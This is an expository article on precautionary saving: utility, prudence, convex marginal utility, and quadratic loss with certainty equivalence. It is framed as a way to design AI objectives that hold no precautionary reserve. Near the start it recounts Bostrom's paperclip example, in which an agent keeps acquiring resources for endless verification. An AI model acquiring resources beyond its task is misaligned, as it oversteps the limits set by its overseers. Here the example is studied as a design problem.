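# Objectives with no precautionary motive: quadratic loss, risk neutrality and capped expectations

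## What a precautionary reserve is, and how it differs from other reasons to accumulate

A precautionary reserve is the extra stock an agent holds because some quantity is uncertain, compared with what it would hold if that quantity were certain to equal its mean. An agent here is anything that chooses actions by their expected results, such as a household, a firm or a piece of software. Economists have mostly studied households, where they call it precautionary saving. *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth* (Carroll and Kimball, 2006) defines this as "additional saving that results from the knowledge that future income is risky" and traces the standard analysis to a two-period model that Hayne Leland published in 1968.

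The same incentive appears in writing on artificial intelligence, where one worry is that a capable system might take far more resources than its task needs. Giving the system a goal it can finish may not prevent this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains why, using an agent whose only final goal is "to make 32 paperclips". After building them, the agent could still use extra resources to verify that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, then run a second batch of tests, and a third. Each batch adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and keeps acquiring the means to test, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book, gives a version with ten paperclips, in which trying to become more certain is always worth more to the agent than stopping.

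Suppose an agent needs at least 32 sound paperclips, and one in ten of those it makes is faulty. If exactly nine tenths of every batch were sound, a batch of 36 would be enough. But if each clip independently has a 0.9 probability of being sound, a batch of 36 contains at least 32 sound clips only about 71% of the time. A batch of 40 raises this to about 98%, and larger batches get closer to 100% without reaching it. The wire for every clip beyond the 36th is a precautionary reserve, because the agent would not need it if the number of sound clips were certain.

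In Bostrom's example, unlimited acquisition follows if it has no relevant cost to the agent. When resources do have a cost, the reserve has a definite size, and calculating it requires a few terms.

### Utility, marginal utility and risk aversion

A utility function u assigns a number to each amount of a resource, with larger numbers for better outcomes. Quiggin (2023), in *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism*, presents it as a way to compare how much an extra unit would benefit one person or another. The same comparison works between one person's present and future, or between a lucky and an unlucky future. When outcomes are uncertain, an action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The standard assumption is that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

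Marginal utility, written u′, is the gain in utility from one more unit. It usually falls as the amount grows, so an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The classic utility function with this property is the logarithm, which Quiggin traces to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. With u(x) = ln x, marginal utility is 1/x, so a small increase is worth five times as much to an agent with 2 units as to an agent with 10.

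Falling marginal utility makes an agent risk averse, meaning that it prefers the mean of a gamble to the gamble itself. An even chance of 4 or 12 units has a mean of 8, but an agent with log utility would accept a sure 6.93 instead, because losing 4 units from the mean matters more to it than gaining 4. An agent can dislike a gamble without being inclined to prepare for it. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, keeps the term "risk aversion" for the dislike and calls the propensity to prepare "prudence".

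### Solving the problem twice

The precautionary reserve is the agent's optimal stock when a quantity is uncertain, minus its optimal stock when that quantity is replaced by its mean and nothing else changes.

An example from Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, gives whole numbers. An agent has 10 units now. Later it will receive either 0 or 8 more, with equal chance, and after that nothing else happens. It can carry over s units, which neither grow nor spoil. It has log utility in each period and gives both periods the same weight, so it maximizes

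ln(10 − s) + ½ ln(s) + ½ ln(8 + s).

At the best s, a small shift in either direction gains nothing. The marginal utility of a unit used now must therefore equal the expected marginal utility of a unit kept for later. This is the first-order condition:

1/(10 − s) = ½ · 1/s + ½ · 1/(8 + s).

Clearing the fractions gives s² + s − 20 = 0, whose only positive solution is s = 4. Both sides of the original equation then equal 1/6. The agent uses 6 units now and will have either 4 or 12 later.

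Now suppose the later supply is surely 4, the mean of 0 and 8. The agent maximizes ln(10 − s) + ln(4 + s), and the condition becomes

1/(10 − s) = 1/(4 + s),

which gives s = 3 and leaves 7 units for each period. The precautionary reserve is 4 − 3 = 1.

The agent carries the extra unit because of the shape of marginal utility. If the agent facing the uncertain supply carried only 3 units, it would have 3 or 11 later, still 7 on average. Marginal utility is 0.333 at 3 units and 0.091 at 11, an average of 0.212, while a unit used now is worth 1/7, or 0.143. The average is higher because falling from 7 units to 3 raises marginal utility by more than rising from 7 to 11 lowers it. The agent therefore carries more forward until marginal utility now equals average marginal utility later.

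An agent that doesn't know whether 8 units or none will arrive carries over 4, which turns out to be the wrong amount either way. It would have carried over 1 if it had known that 8 were coming, and 5 if it had known that none were. Those two choices average 3, one unit less than it carries without knowing.

The size of the reserve depends on the spread. If the later supply is 4 + ε or 4 − ε with equal chance, Ventura and Horioka's solution is s = (−1 + √(49 + 2ε²))/2, which gives the following values.

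| Later supply | Stock carried over | Precautionary reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 3.00 | 0 |
| 3 or 5 | 3.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 or 6 | 3.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 or 7 | 3.59 | 0.59 |
| 0 or 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

For a small spread ε, the reserve is roughly ε²/14, so doubling the spread about quadruples the reserve. An agent with this objective holds almost no reserve against minor uncertainty but a substantial one against the chance of being left with nothing.

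The figures also depend on what the agent can do about the risk. In the table, carrying units over is its only protection. Ventura and Horioka then let the agent buy claims from a risk-neutral partner for half a unit each, and each claim pays one unit if the supply fails. With a supply of 0 or 8, the agent buys 8 claims and borrows 1 unit against the future, so it ends up with 7 units whether or not the supply fails. It gives up 3 units of present use, the same as under certainty, because the partner bears the risk. Whether an objective produces a reserve therefore depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the objective.

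Carroll and Kimball use "precautionary saving" only for the current cut in spending that risk causes, and they call the stock built up from past cuts "precautionary wealth". A precautionary reserve is a stock in this sense. The flow and the stock are the same single unit in the two-period example, but the distinction matters when there are more than two periods.

### Other reasons to accumulate

Of the 4 units the agent carries over, 3 have nothing to do with uncertainty. The agent has 10 units now and expects 4 later, so carrying over 3 leaves it with 7 now and an expected 7 later. An agent whose objective has no precautionary motive could still carry over those 3 units.

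Someone who looked only at the store could easily misread it. Small changes to the example produce the same 4 units with no uncertainty anywhere:

| Reason for holding | What the agent faces | Stock carried over | Precautionary reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution (plus the expected drop) | Later supply 0 or 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Return on resources | Later supply surely 4; each unit carried over becomes 2 | 4 | 0 |
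| Foreseen shortfall | Later supply surely 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Holding valued as such | Later supply surely 4; each unit held adds 1/24 to utility | 4 | 0 |

Economists distinguished these reasons long before anyone modeled them mathematically. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes lists eight motives for not spending one's income. The first is Precaution, which means building a reserve against unforeseen contingencies. He lists Foresight (providing for anticipated needs, such as old age), Calculation (earning interest) and Avarice (unwillingness to spend) separately.

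The most direct reason to accumulate resources is that they earn a return. If one unit becomes two by waiting, it is worth keeping even when the future is perfectly known. The superintelligent agent in Bostrom's paper has both this motive and a precautionary one. It uses surplus resources for backup systems and perimeter defences to guard against something going wrong. It also earns a return on resources by building computers to work out better uses for what it already has. Removing the precautionary motive would weaken the case for the defences but not the case for the computers.

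A foreseen shortfall is the motive that people most often confuse with precaution, and the everyday phrase for it doesn't help. Wang (2006), in *Generalizing the permanent-income hypothesis*, splits the saving of a forward-looking household into three parts, exactly and without approximation. In this model the household's marginal utility falls off exponentially as consumption rises, at a rate γ that measures its risk aversion. It can lend and borrow at interest rate r, and its income drifts back toward a long-run mean at speed κ. The three parts are:

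- Saving for an expected fall in income: κ/(r + κ) times the gap between current income and its long-run mean. With r at 5% and κ at 15%, the household saves three quarters of any temporary excess.
- Saving because interest outweighs impatience: (r − β)/(γr), where β is the rate at which the household discounts the future. This is negative if the household is impatient enough.
- Precautionary saving: γrσ²/(2(r + κ)²) when income shocks have a constant variance σ². It is zero when σ is zero.

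The first part contains neither γ nor σ. Wang notes that it doesn't depend on the utility function and that any forward-looking model of consumption contains it. The claim holds only if the agent wants to spread its use over time. With linear utility and no interest, the agent in the stock example would be indifferent among all values of s. For agents that want to spread their use, removing the precautionary motive leaves this part in place.

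Wang calls this first part saving "for a rainy day", a phrase taken from Campbell (1987), *Does Saving Anticipate Declining Labor Income?*, where it means saving because one rationally expects income to decline. If people save for that reason, high saving should predict falling income, and Campbell tested this on quarterly United States data for 1953–84. If a household saved only because its future income was uncertain, and not because it expected a decline, its saving would not predict falling income.

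Specialists differ on what counts as precautionary saving. In an earlier version of their paper, Ventura and Horioka consider a consumer with quadratic utility who has 20 units now and will have either 20 or 0 later, with equal chance. The consumer saves 5, and they call this "intertemporal precautionary saving" because the risk of a loss prompts it. But the same consumer would also save 5 if it were certain to receive 10 units later, so that it could use 15 in each period. By the two-solution comparison, the precautionary reserve is therefore zero, and the consumer saves the 5 units because it expects to have less later. This classification is more useful for designing an objective, because no change in the agent's attitude to uncertainty would affect those 5 units.

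The remaining motive is the value an agent places on holding resources, apart from spending them. Carroll (1998), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that the saving of the richest households cannot be explained by models in which wealth only pays for later consumption, whether their own or their heirs'. He argues that the simplest model that fits treats wealth either as an end in itself or as a source of services such as power and status. *Utility from Accumulation* applies the same idea to saving, gifts and bequests, and finds that it helps to explain several regularities that otherwise look inconsistent with optimizing behaviour. An agent that values wealth in this way accumulates even under perfect certainty, so making it indifferent to risk does not remove the motive.

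Nobody observes how much wealth real households would hold without uncertainty, so estimates of precautionary wealth vary. Carroll and Kimball cite work that puts it at a few percent of wealth for Italian households and 20–50% for typical American ones, and they doubt that behaviour differs that much. One problem is that people who tolerate risk may both choose risky jobs and save little. Of the studies they describe, Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln's study of East Germans around the fall of the Berlin Wall comes closest to the missing comparison. Before the Wall fell, civil servants faced about the same income uncertainty as everyone else. Afterwards, uncertainty rose steeply for most workers, while civil servants kept practically risk-free jobs. Saving rates rose sharply for most East Germans but not for civil servants. Expected incomes may have changed at the same time, so the study doesn't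 match the definition exactly, but it is decent evidence that the precautionary motive is real and sizeable.

An objective is easier to examine than a household because its designer can write it down and solve the problem with and without uncertainty. The questions are which objectives make the difference in accumulation zero, and what agents with those objectives do worse as a result. The candidates are quadratic loss, risk neutrality and a cap on expected satisfaction, each compared with the log-utility agent with its one spare unit.

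## Testing an objective on paper and in behaviour

Solving the stock problem twice gives the exact reserve for one utility function in one situation. The shape of marginal utility is usually enough to determine whether uncertainty will raise the stock. Leland showed in his 1968 model, as did the economist Agnar Sandmo in 1970, that an agent that can protect itself only by storing will store more under uncertainty if its marginal utility is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

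### Why convexity matters and risk aversion is not enough

Suppose the agent has m units now, carries over a units and later receives an uncertain supply y with mean ȳ. The first-order condition from the stock example becomes

u′(m − a) = E[u′(a + y)],

where E stands for the mean over the possible values of y.

Let a₀ be the stock the agent would carry if y were certain to equal ȳ, so that u′(m − a₀) = u′(a₀ + ȳ). Now let y vary around the same mean. The average of a convex function over several points is at least as high as its value at their mean (this is Jensen's inequality), so

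E[u′(a₀ + y)] ≥ u′(a₀ + ȳ) = u′(m − a₀).

If the curve bends within the range of possible supplies, the inequality is strict. At a₀ a unit kept is then worth more than a unit used, so the agent carries more than a₀. If u′ is concave, the inequality reverses and the agent carries less than a₀. If u′ is a straight line over every possible amount, a₀ remains the best choice however wide the spread.

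In this argument, risk aversion (u″ < 0) only ensures that carrying more raises the left side and lowers the right side, so that they meet just once. It doesn't determine which way uncertainty moves the meeting point. Ventura and Horioka illustrate this with three marginal utility curves, one convex, one straight and one concave, that touch at one point and have the same slope there. At that point the three agents are equally risk averse by the usual measure, −u″/u′, but they respond differently to the same risk.

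In the stock example, the agent has 10 units now and will receive 0 or 8 later. Under certainty, it would use 7 units in each period. At 7 units, every utility function in the table except the linear one has −u″/u′ = 1/7.

| Utility u(x) | Marginal utility u′ | Sign of u″ | Sign of u‴ | Prudence −u‴/u″ | Precautionary reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) | none |
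| Quadratic: 14x − x²/2 | 14 − x | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential: −e^(−x/7) | e^(−x/7)/7 | − | + | 1/7 | 0.54 |
| Logarithmic: ln x | 1/x | − | + | 2/x | 1.00 |
| Cubic: 147x − x³/3 | 147 − x² | − | − | −1/x | −0.57 |

The four risk-averse agents dislike gambles about equally. Each would swap an even chance of 3 or 11 units for a sure amount between 5.7 and 6. Yet uncertainty leads the log agent to add one unit to its stock and the cubic agent to hold less, while the quadratic agent's stock stays the same. The linear agent is indifferent among all stock levels, with or without uncertainty.

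Kimball cites a generalization by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz that extends the same reasoning beyond a store of goods. An agent chooses a variable δ without knowing a quantity θ. If the marginal value of δ is convex in θ, making θ more variable raises the best δ. For a paperclip maker, δ could be the number of spare clips to make or the number of extra tests to run. The designer has to check how the value of one more test varies with the unknown quantity, which may be harder than differentiating a utility function three times.

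### How strong the motive is

Kimball's measure of strength copies the theory of risk aversion, with marginal utility in place of utility. In that theory, the risk premium is the sure loss that lowers utility as much as a gamble does. His precautionary premium ψ is the sure loss that raises marginal utility as much as the gamble does. If x is the mean amount and ε is a risk with mean zero, ψ solves

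u′(x − ψ) = E[u′(x + ε)].

In the stock example, the log agent carries 4 units and ends up with 4 or 12, a mean of 8. Its average marginal utility is 1/6, the same as if it were sure to have 6, so the premium ψ is 8 − 6 = 2. An agent facing a supply of 0 or 8 therefore stores as much as one that is sure to receive 2, which is the mean supply of 4 minus the premium. The reserve is 1 unit, half the premium, because an agent that expects to lose 2 units later uses one unit less in each period.

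For a small risk with variance σ², Kimball shows that

ψ ≈ ½σ² · (−u‴/u″).

Kimball calls the factor in brackets absolute prudence. It is 2/x for log utility, so a mean of 8 and a variance of 16 give a premium of ½ · 16 · 2/8 = 2. The formula is exact for log utility when the risk has two equally likely outcomes; otherwise it is an approximation. Kimball also proves that if one utility function has more prudence than another at every level, it has the larger premium for every risk, not just small ones.

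Prudence and risk aversion are linked by how risk aversion changes as the agent gets richer. If A stands for −u″/u′, then

−u‴/u″ = A − A′/A.

Prudence is thus greater than risk aversion when A falls with wealth, as it does for log utility, and smaller when A rises. *On the Concavity of the Consumption Function* (Carroll and Kimball, 1995) sorts common utility functions by the ratio of prudence to risk aversion, u‴u′/u″². The ratio is 0 for quadratic utility, 1 for exponential utility and more than 1 for the family that includes log utility. For log utility itself, it is 2.

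Compensating an agent for a risk may not stop it from preparing for that risk. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility plans to use 8 units now and 8 later, but then faces an even chance of gaining or losing 4 units later. An extra 0.94 units later would make up for the lost utility, but the agent would need an extra 1.66 before it went back to using 8 now. With only 0.94, it still uses less now and stores more.

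Kimball applies a theorem by John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser to show that, for many common utility functions including the logarithm, the premium for two independent risks together exceeds the sum of their separate premiums. With a mean of 8 units, the log agent's premium is 0.5 for one risk of plus or minus 2 and 1.14 for two such risks. Testing an objective against one uncertain quantity at a time would therefore understate the reserve it produces when several are uncertain.

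### What a designer cannot have

A designer might want an agent that always prefers more, dislikes gambles at every level, and never holds a reserve because of uncertainty. No utility function produces all three behaviours if the amount the agent could have is unlimited.

If marginal utility is convex over any stretch, then some combination of present holdings and uncertain supply will land the agent there, and it will hold a reserve. Avoiding that everywhere requires a u′ that is concave or straight throughout. Such a curve never rises above any of its tangents, so for any x and any larger amount z,

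u′(z) ≤ u′(x) + u″(x)(z − x).

Because u″(x) is negative, the right side falls steadily and reaches zero at

z = x + u′(x)/(−u″(x)) = x + 1/A(x).

Past that point marginal utility would be negative, which contradicts the assumption that the agent always prefers more. A risk-averse objective with no precautionary motive must therefore either reach a satiation point or stop applying, and this must happen no more than 1/A above any level the designer picks.

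For the agents in the table, A is 1/7 at 7 units, so a function with no precautionary motive must satiate by 14 units. The quadratic function satiates at exactly 14 and the cubic one at about 12.1. Halving A at 7 units would raise the limit to 21. The limit grows without bound as A approaches zero, so linear utility, for which A is zero, need not satiate.

The range can end because of a limit in the world instead of a feature of the utility function. If an agent can never have more than 13 units, its marginal utility could fall in a straight line up to 13 and flatten out beyond that, with no satiation point. But the agent would still be nearly satiated at 13 units, where a further unit would be worth at most one seventh of what it was worth at 7. And if the designer had underestimated how much the agent could get, the precautionary motive would return once those larger amounts were possible.

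Economists modelling people rarely assume that they have no prudence. Without prudence, absolute risk aversion, A, must rise with wealth, so a person would put less money into risky investments as they became richer. Kimball calls the opposite assumption "almost universally considered a reasonable, or even obligatory assumption". A designer isn't trying to describe people and can accept this behaviour, but must also accept that the agent gains nothing from doing better beyond the satiation point.

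Satiation alone does not remove the precautionary motive either. Under an objective whose marginal utility is 1 up to K and 0 above it, an agent whose mean amount is already above K can still gain from storing more if it might end up below K.

### More than two periods

Over a longer horizon, the agent weighs present use against the value of the stock it carries into the next period, so the value function replaces u on the right side of the first-order condition. A lemma in Carroll and Kimball's paper implies that if u has convex marginal utility and the agent faces no borrowing limit, the value function also has a convex derivative. Starting from the same holdings, the agent therefore still carries over at least as much when the next supply is uncertain as when it is certain.

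The agent's average stock over time can nevertheless fall. The economists Mark Huggett and Edouard Vidon showed in 2002 that a positive third derivative does not guarantee more accumulation over many periods. For a three-period example, suppose marginal utility is 20 − 2x up to 6 units and 14 − x from 6 to 14, which is convex because the slope becomes gentler at 6. The agent gives each period half the weight of the one before. It starts with 14 units, receives 4 in the second period and receives nothing in the third.

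| | Second supply surely 4 | Second supply 1 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock after period 1 | 4 | 4.10 |
| Stock after period 2 | 2 | 0.06 or 3.55 (mean 1.81) |

Uncertainty raises the first stock by 0.10 and lowers the average second stock by 0.19. The agent cuts its storage by two thirds of any shortfall in supply but raises it by only half of any surplus. Rounding off the kink and slightly bending the straight pieces would make u‴ positive everywhere and leave these figures almost unchanged.

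The example needs an unusual utility function. Carroll and Kimball prove that for the quadratic, exponential and logarithmic families, among others, an extra unit of holdings raises present use by no more when holdings are high than when they are low. Good luck then adds at least as much to the stock as equally large bad luck removes, so the reversal in the example can't occur. For an objective outside those families, the designer should work out the stock at every date instead of relying on the sign of u‴.

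### Widening the spread and measuring the stock

The test on paper doesn't help if the agent's objective isn't written down or the agent may not follow it. In the behavioural test, the experimenter fixes the agent's present holdings and the mean of its later supply, widens the spread of that supply, and records how much the agent carries over. If the agent carries over more as the spread widens, that is evidence of a precautionary motive. Testing several spreads, including zero, is better than testing two.

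The test can also estimate prudence. The tester replaces the uncertain supply with a certain one and lowers it until the agent stores as much as it did under uncertainty. For the log agent facing 0 or 8, that certain supply is 2. The gap between 2 and the mean of 4 is ψ. Doubling ψ and dividing by the variance of 16 gives 2 · 2/16 = 0.25, which is the prudence of log utility at 8 units. The tester doesn't need to know the utility function, and the agent's impatience doesn't bias the comparison because it affects both situations equally.

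Duffy and Orland (2020), in *Liquidity constraints and buffer stock savings*, varied the spread of income for 150 students at the University of California, Irvine. Each student went through 30 "lives" of three periods, choosing how much to save or borrow in the first two. Income in each period was a random whole number with a mean of 70. It ranged from 35 to 105 for 100 of the students and from 60 to 80 for the other 50. Students earned 0.77 ln(c) dollars for spending c units in a period, so they had a financial reason to act as if they had log utility. In half of the lives, they could not borrow in the second period. Average saving in the first period was as follows:

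| | Income 60–80 | Income 35–105 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing allowed | 1.42 | 8.62 | 7.21 (p = 0.002) |
| No borrowing in period 2 | −0.55 | 6.97 | 7.52 (p = 0.001) |

The wider spread raised saving by about a tenth of mean income in both versions, and chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. Duffy and Orland registered only the comparison with the borrowing limit in advance. They left out the other because their formula predicts average saving of zero for both spreads when borrowing is allowed. But that formula replaces each uncertain income with its mean, which is correct for quadratic utility and not for the log utility that the students had a reason to follow. By Kimball's approximation, log utility predicts average saving of about 3 units with the wide spread and 0.3 with the narrow one, a gap of about 2.7. The students' gap was more than twice that.

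Much of the excess may come from reluctance to borrow. The spread applied to the first income as well as the later ones, and the students knew their first income when they chose. Under Duffy and Orland's formula, a student should save two thirds of any first income above 70 and borrow two thirds of any shortfall below it. A student who followed this rule but refused to borrow would save 5.9 units on average with the wide spread and 1.7 with the narrow one, a gap of 4.2 without any concern about later uncertainty. Duffy and Orland find that a model of debt-averse students fits the wide-spread data best. The experiment is good evidence that people save more when incomes vary more, but it doesn't isolate the precautionary motive.

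Dhami, Hajimoladarvish and Georgalos (2023), in *Precautionary Savings, Loss Aversion, and Risk*, avoid this problem by keeping first-period income certain. At a laboratory in the United Kingdom, 79 students chose how much to save before a random gain or loss in the second period. They saved more when the possible gain and loss were larger. In 46% of the choices, students planned to use less now than they expected to use later, which Dhami and colleagues count as precautionary. The two amounts were equal in 18% of the choices, and students used more now in the other 36%. Some of the students who used more now may only have been impatient. Comparing the same person's saving at different spreads between gain and loss largely removes the effect of impatience.

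The results from Dhami and colleagues also suggest that people respond to a spread for reasons besides convex marginal utility. They measured each student's loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Raising the possible gain or loss from 500 units to 2,000 increased saving by 302 units more among loss-averse students than among the rest. The model they set out to test predicted no such difference, and they find the result hard to reconcile with the main alternatives. The sign of u‴ may therefore not explain all the behaviour of an agent that treats losses and gains asymmetrically.

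### What can mimic or hide the effect

The easiest mistake is to change the mean. If the tester adds a chance of losing supplies without an equally valuable chance of gaining some, expected supplies fall, and even an agent with quadratic utility will store more, like the consumer who saved 5 units against a possible loss.

Trading can produce a similar false signal. Ventura and Horioka describe a quadratic agent that has 4 units now and will have either 4 + ε or 4 − ε later. It can trade claims that pay one unit in the good case, at half a unit each. It sells 2ε claims and stores the ε units it receives, which leaves it with 4 units in every period whatever happens. Its store therefore grows one for one with ε, although its prudence is zero. A tester who also recorded present use would see it stay at 4 and could tell that the agent was giving nothing up. Trading can also make a prudent agent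 store less as its risk grows, as the log agent that could buy such claims did in the stock example.

Resources outside the test can hide a precautionary motive almost completely. If the log agent in the stock example had another 100 units in each period, its reserve would shrink from 1 unit to 0.07, and a tester who didn't know about the extra units could easily conclude that the agent had no precautionary motive. In *Prudential Saving*, Bostian and Heinzel (2011) gave 20 students at the University of Virginia between 30 and 60 saving problems each, with real payments separated by 2 to 14 days. Their model fitted the choices very poorly until they added an estimate of the students' other spending, about $1,620 a month. They then found an average relative prudence (prudence multiplied by the amount consumed) of 3.90 without outliers, compared with 2 for log utility. This estimate is rough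 because the sample was tiny, the method assumed that prudence exists, and they report no standard errors.

A narrow spread also makes the effect hard to detect. Doubling a small spread roughly quadruples the reserve, which cuts the number of trials needed to detect the effect to about a sixteenth, as long as the random variation in the agent's choices stays the same. A test therefore works best with a wide spread and an agent that has little else to draw on.

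Testers can also look for prudence without storage by offering a choice between two lotteries. An agent might start with 8 units and face two possible misfortunes: a sure loss of 2 units, and a gamble that adds or removes 4 units with equal chance. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides which misfortune the agent faces. In the second, the toss decides whether it faces both or neither. A prudent agent prefers to keep the misfortunes apart, so the log agent picks the first lottery, while the quadratic agent from the table is indifferent.

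Bostian and Heinzel warn that attitudes measured with lotteries may not carry over to choices about time. *Higher order risk attitudes, demographics, and financial decisions* provides some evidence that they do. It reports that most participants made prudent lottery choices and that the more prudent ones saved more outside the laboratory. All of this evidence comes from people, so it is a poor guide to a software agent, which needs its own test.

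An agent may also fail to respond to the spread because it hasn't understood the problem. Duffy and Orland's students came 15 to 25% closer to the theoretical predictions during the session, and those who did better on a test of reflective thinking were generally closer to the predictions. A tester who finds no response to the spread should also check how the agent responds to a foreseen shortage. In the stock example, lowering a guaranteed later supply from 4 to 2 raises the best stock from 3 to 4 for both the log agent and the quadratic agent. If an agent makes that adjustment but stores the same amount however wide the spread, it understands scarcity and has no precautionary motive over the range tested. If it responds to neither change, it may be risk neutral, or it may not be planning at all.

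## Using quadratic loss

An agent with quadratic loss passes the behavioural test. Its designer picks a target t, and the agent minimizes the expected squared distance between t and X, the amount it ends up with. Missing by 2 units is four times as bad as missing by 1, whether the agent ends up above or below the target.

### Why only the mean matters

Let μ be the mean of X. The distance from the target splits into a predictable part and an unpredictable one: X − t = (μ − t) + (X − μ). Squaring this and taking the mean gives

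E(X − t)² = (E[X] − t)² + Var(X).

The cross term disappears because X − μ is zero on average. If the agent's action moves the mean but not the variance, the Var(X) term is constant, so the best action is the one that would be best if X were certain to equal its mean. This property is called certainty equivalence.

In the stock example (10 units now, 0 or 8 later, s carried over), let the agent's utility in each period be u(c) = −(20 − c)²/2, so that marginal utility is 20 − c. The first-order condition is

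20 − (10 − s) = ½(20 − s) + ½(20 − s − 8),

or 10 + s = 16 − s, which gives s = 3. With a later supply of exactly 4, the right side is 20 − s − 4, which is also 16 − s. The agent carries 3 units in both cases, and the precautionary reserve is zero. The target appears once on each side and cancels, so another target would give the same 3 units.

The agent is still worse off under uncertainty. Its total loss is 169 when the supply is certain and 177 when it is not, and the difference of 8 is half the variance of 16. It would prefer a steadier supply, but it can't make the supply steadier by carrying more or less.

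Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, point out that replacing uncertain quantities with their means can be ambiguous. Suppose an unknown factor is 1 or 9 with equal chance, so its mean is 5. An engineer who wrote the same factor as the square of a number that is 1 or 3 would replace that number with its mean, 2, and get 4. Their definition avoids this by averaging actions. It takes the best action for an agent who knows the outcome in advance, then averages those actions across outcomes, weighting each by the outcome's probability given what the agent has actually observed. In the stock example, the two informed choices average 3 units, which is what the quadratic agent carries.

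### The Simon–Theil theorem

Herbert Simon extended the result to many periods in 1956, and Henri Theil generalized it the following year. Simon was working on production planning at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, funded by the United States Air Force and Navy. As Klein recounts in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*, the planners needed a rule that a middle manager could set up in a few hours with a desk calculator and that a clerk could update in five minutes a month. With a quadratic cost, they had to estimate only the expected value of future demand, not its whole probability distribution.

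Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, states the result for the first action of a plan. Under certain conditions, the action that maximizes expected utility is the same as the one a planner would take after setting every uncertain element to its mean. The conditions are:

- The objective is quadratic.
- The dynamics are linear, so each period's amounts are fixed multiples of earlier amounts and actions, plus noise.
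- The noise is simply added on, and no action changes its spread.
- No limit binds, so the rule never calls for something the agent cannot do.

The last condition is easy to overlook. The solution to the production model that Simon helped develop is a linear rule, and according to the University of Iowa lecture slides *Quadratic Criterion / Linear Dynamics*, this rule can give negative quantities. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, also assume that the noise is normally distributed, which keeps the best forecasts linear, but the argument below needs only a mean and a variance.

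The proof works backward from the last period. Suppose the agent holds m units and that each later supply y is independent of the others, with mean ȳ and variance σ². Let Lₙ(m) be the lowest expected loss it can achieve with n periods left, counting the present one. In the last period it uses everything, so L₁(m) = ½(t − m)². With two periods left, it chooses the stock a that minimizes

½(t − m + a)² + E[½(t − a − y)²].

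By the mean–variance identity, the second term equals ½(t − a − ȳ)² + ½σ². The agent's choice does not affect ½σ², so it picks the same a as it would if σ were zero. The resulting L₂ is a quadratic function of m plus a constant. L₁ is quadratic too, so the same step works for three periods, then four, and so on. With n periods left, the result is

amount used now = (m + (n − 1)ȳ)/n,

Lₙ(m) = (nt − m − (n − 1)ȳ)²/(2n) + ½σ²(1 + ½ + … + 1/(n − 1)).

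The agent adds what it expects to receive to what it has, and divides the total by the number of periods left. The noise appears only in the last term of the loss, which contains neither m nor any action.

For example, an agent with a target of 20 starts with 10 units and has three periods.

| | Later supplies surely 4 | Later supplies 0 or 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Used in period 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Used in period 2 | 6 | 4 or 8 (mean 6) |
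| Used in period 3 | 6 | 0, 4, 8 or 12 (mean 6) |
| Stock after period 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Stock after period 2 | 2 | 0 or 4 (mean 2) |
| Expected total loss | 294 | 306 |

Uncertainty adds 12 to the loss and leaves the average stock unchanged at both dates.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks the theorem numerically for a controller meant to hold a quantity at zero. Each period, 90% of the previous deviation remains, and the loss is the square of the deviation plus the square of the controller's correction. The best correction is about 0.52 units per unit of deviation, whether the standard deviation of the noise is 0 or 3. The constant term in the expected loss grows with the variance, from zero without noise to about 28 at a standard deviation of 1 and about 252 at 3.

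### Planning first and forecasting second

Hansen and Sargent describe how the theorem lets a designer build the agent in two steps. First, the designer finds the best action as if all future supplies were known. In the stock problem, that means using (m + y₂ + … + yₙ)/n now, where y₂ to yₙ are the supplies still to come. The designer then replaces each of those supplies with its best current forecast.

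According to QuantEcon, the first step depends only on the objective and on how actions change the agent's situation, while the second depends only on how the outside world behaves. If supplies become more erratic but their means stay the same, neither the planning rule nor the forecasts inserted into it need to change. Separating the steps also makes the agent easier to inspect, because if its stock looks too large and its planning rule is correct, the remaining explanation is a pessimistic forecast.

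A designer can make noise affect the agent's actions again by asking for extra caution in the forecasts. Hansen and Sargent study an agent that suspects its model of the world is slightly wrong and wants to do well even if the error works against it. The agent plans as before, but forecasts with a model deliberately distorted toward the worst case. The distortion depends on how noisy the world is, so adding this sort of robustness to quadratic loss gives up the property that made it attractive.

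An agent that ignores the spread still responds to events. In the three-period example, an agent that receives nothing in the second period immediately cuts its use from 6 units to 4, and plans to use 4 again in the last period. It does nothing about the bad news until it arrives, then divides the loss over the remaining periods.

Hall (1978), in *Stochastic Implications of the Life Cycle-Permanent Income Hypothesis*, made this pattern the standard description of a forward-looking household. With quadratic utility and an interest rate that just offsets impatience, the first-order condition is

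t − c(now) = E[t − c(next)],

so expected consumption next period equals consumption now. Consumption changes only when the household learns something new, which makes the changes unpredictable.

The size of the response to bad news depends on how long the loss will last. Violante's textbook chapter *Consumption* derives the response for a household that lives indefinitely and can borrow and lend at rate r. A one-off loss of income cuts consumption by r/(1 + r) of the loss, and a permanent loss cuts it by the full amount. At an interest rate of 5%, a household that loses $100 once spends about $4.80 less every year, while one that loses $100 every year spends $100 less every year.

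### How a prudent agent differs

Hall's model was convenient partly because it leaves out the precautionary motive. Wang, in *Caballero Meets Bewley*, says economists assumed quadratic utility to turn that motive off. Research on where the model fails to describe people also shows what a quadratic agent will not do.

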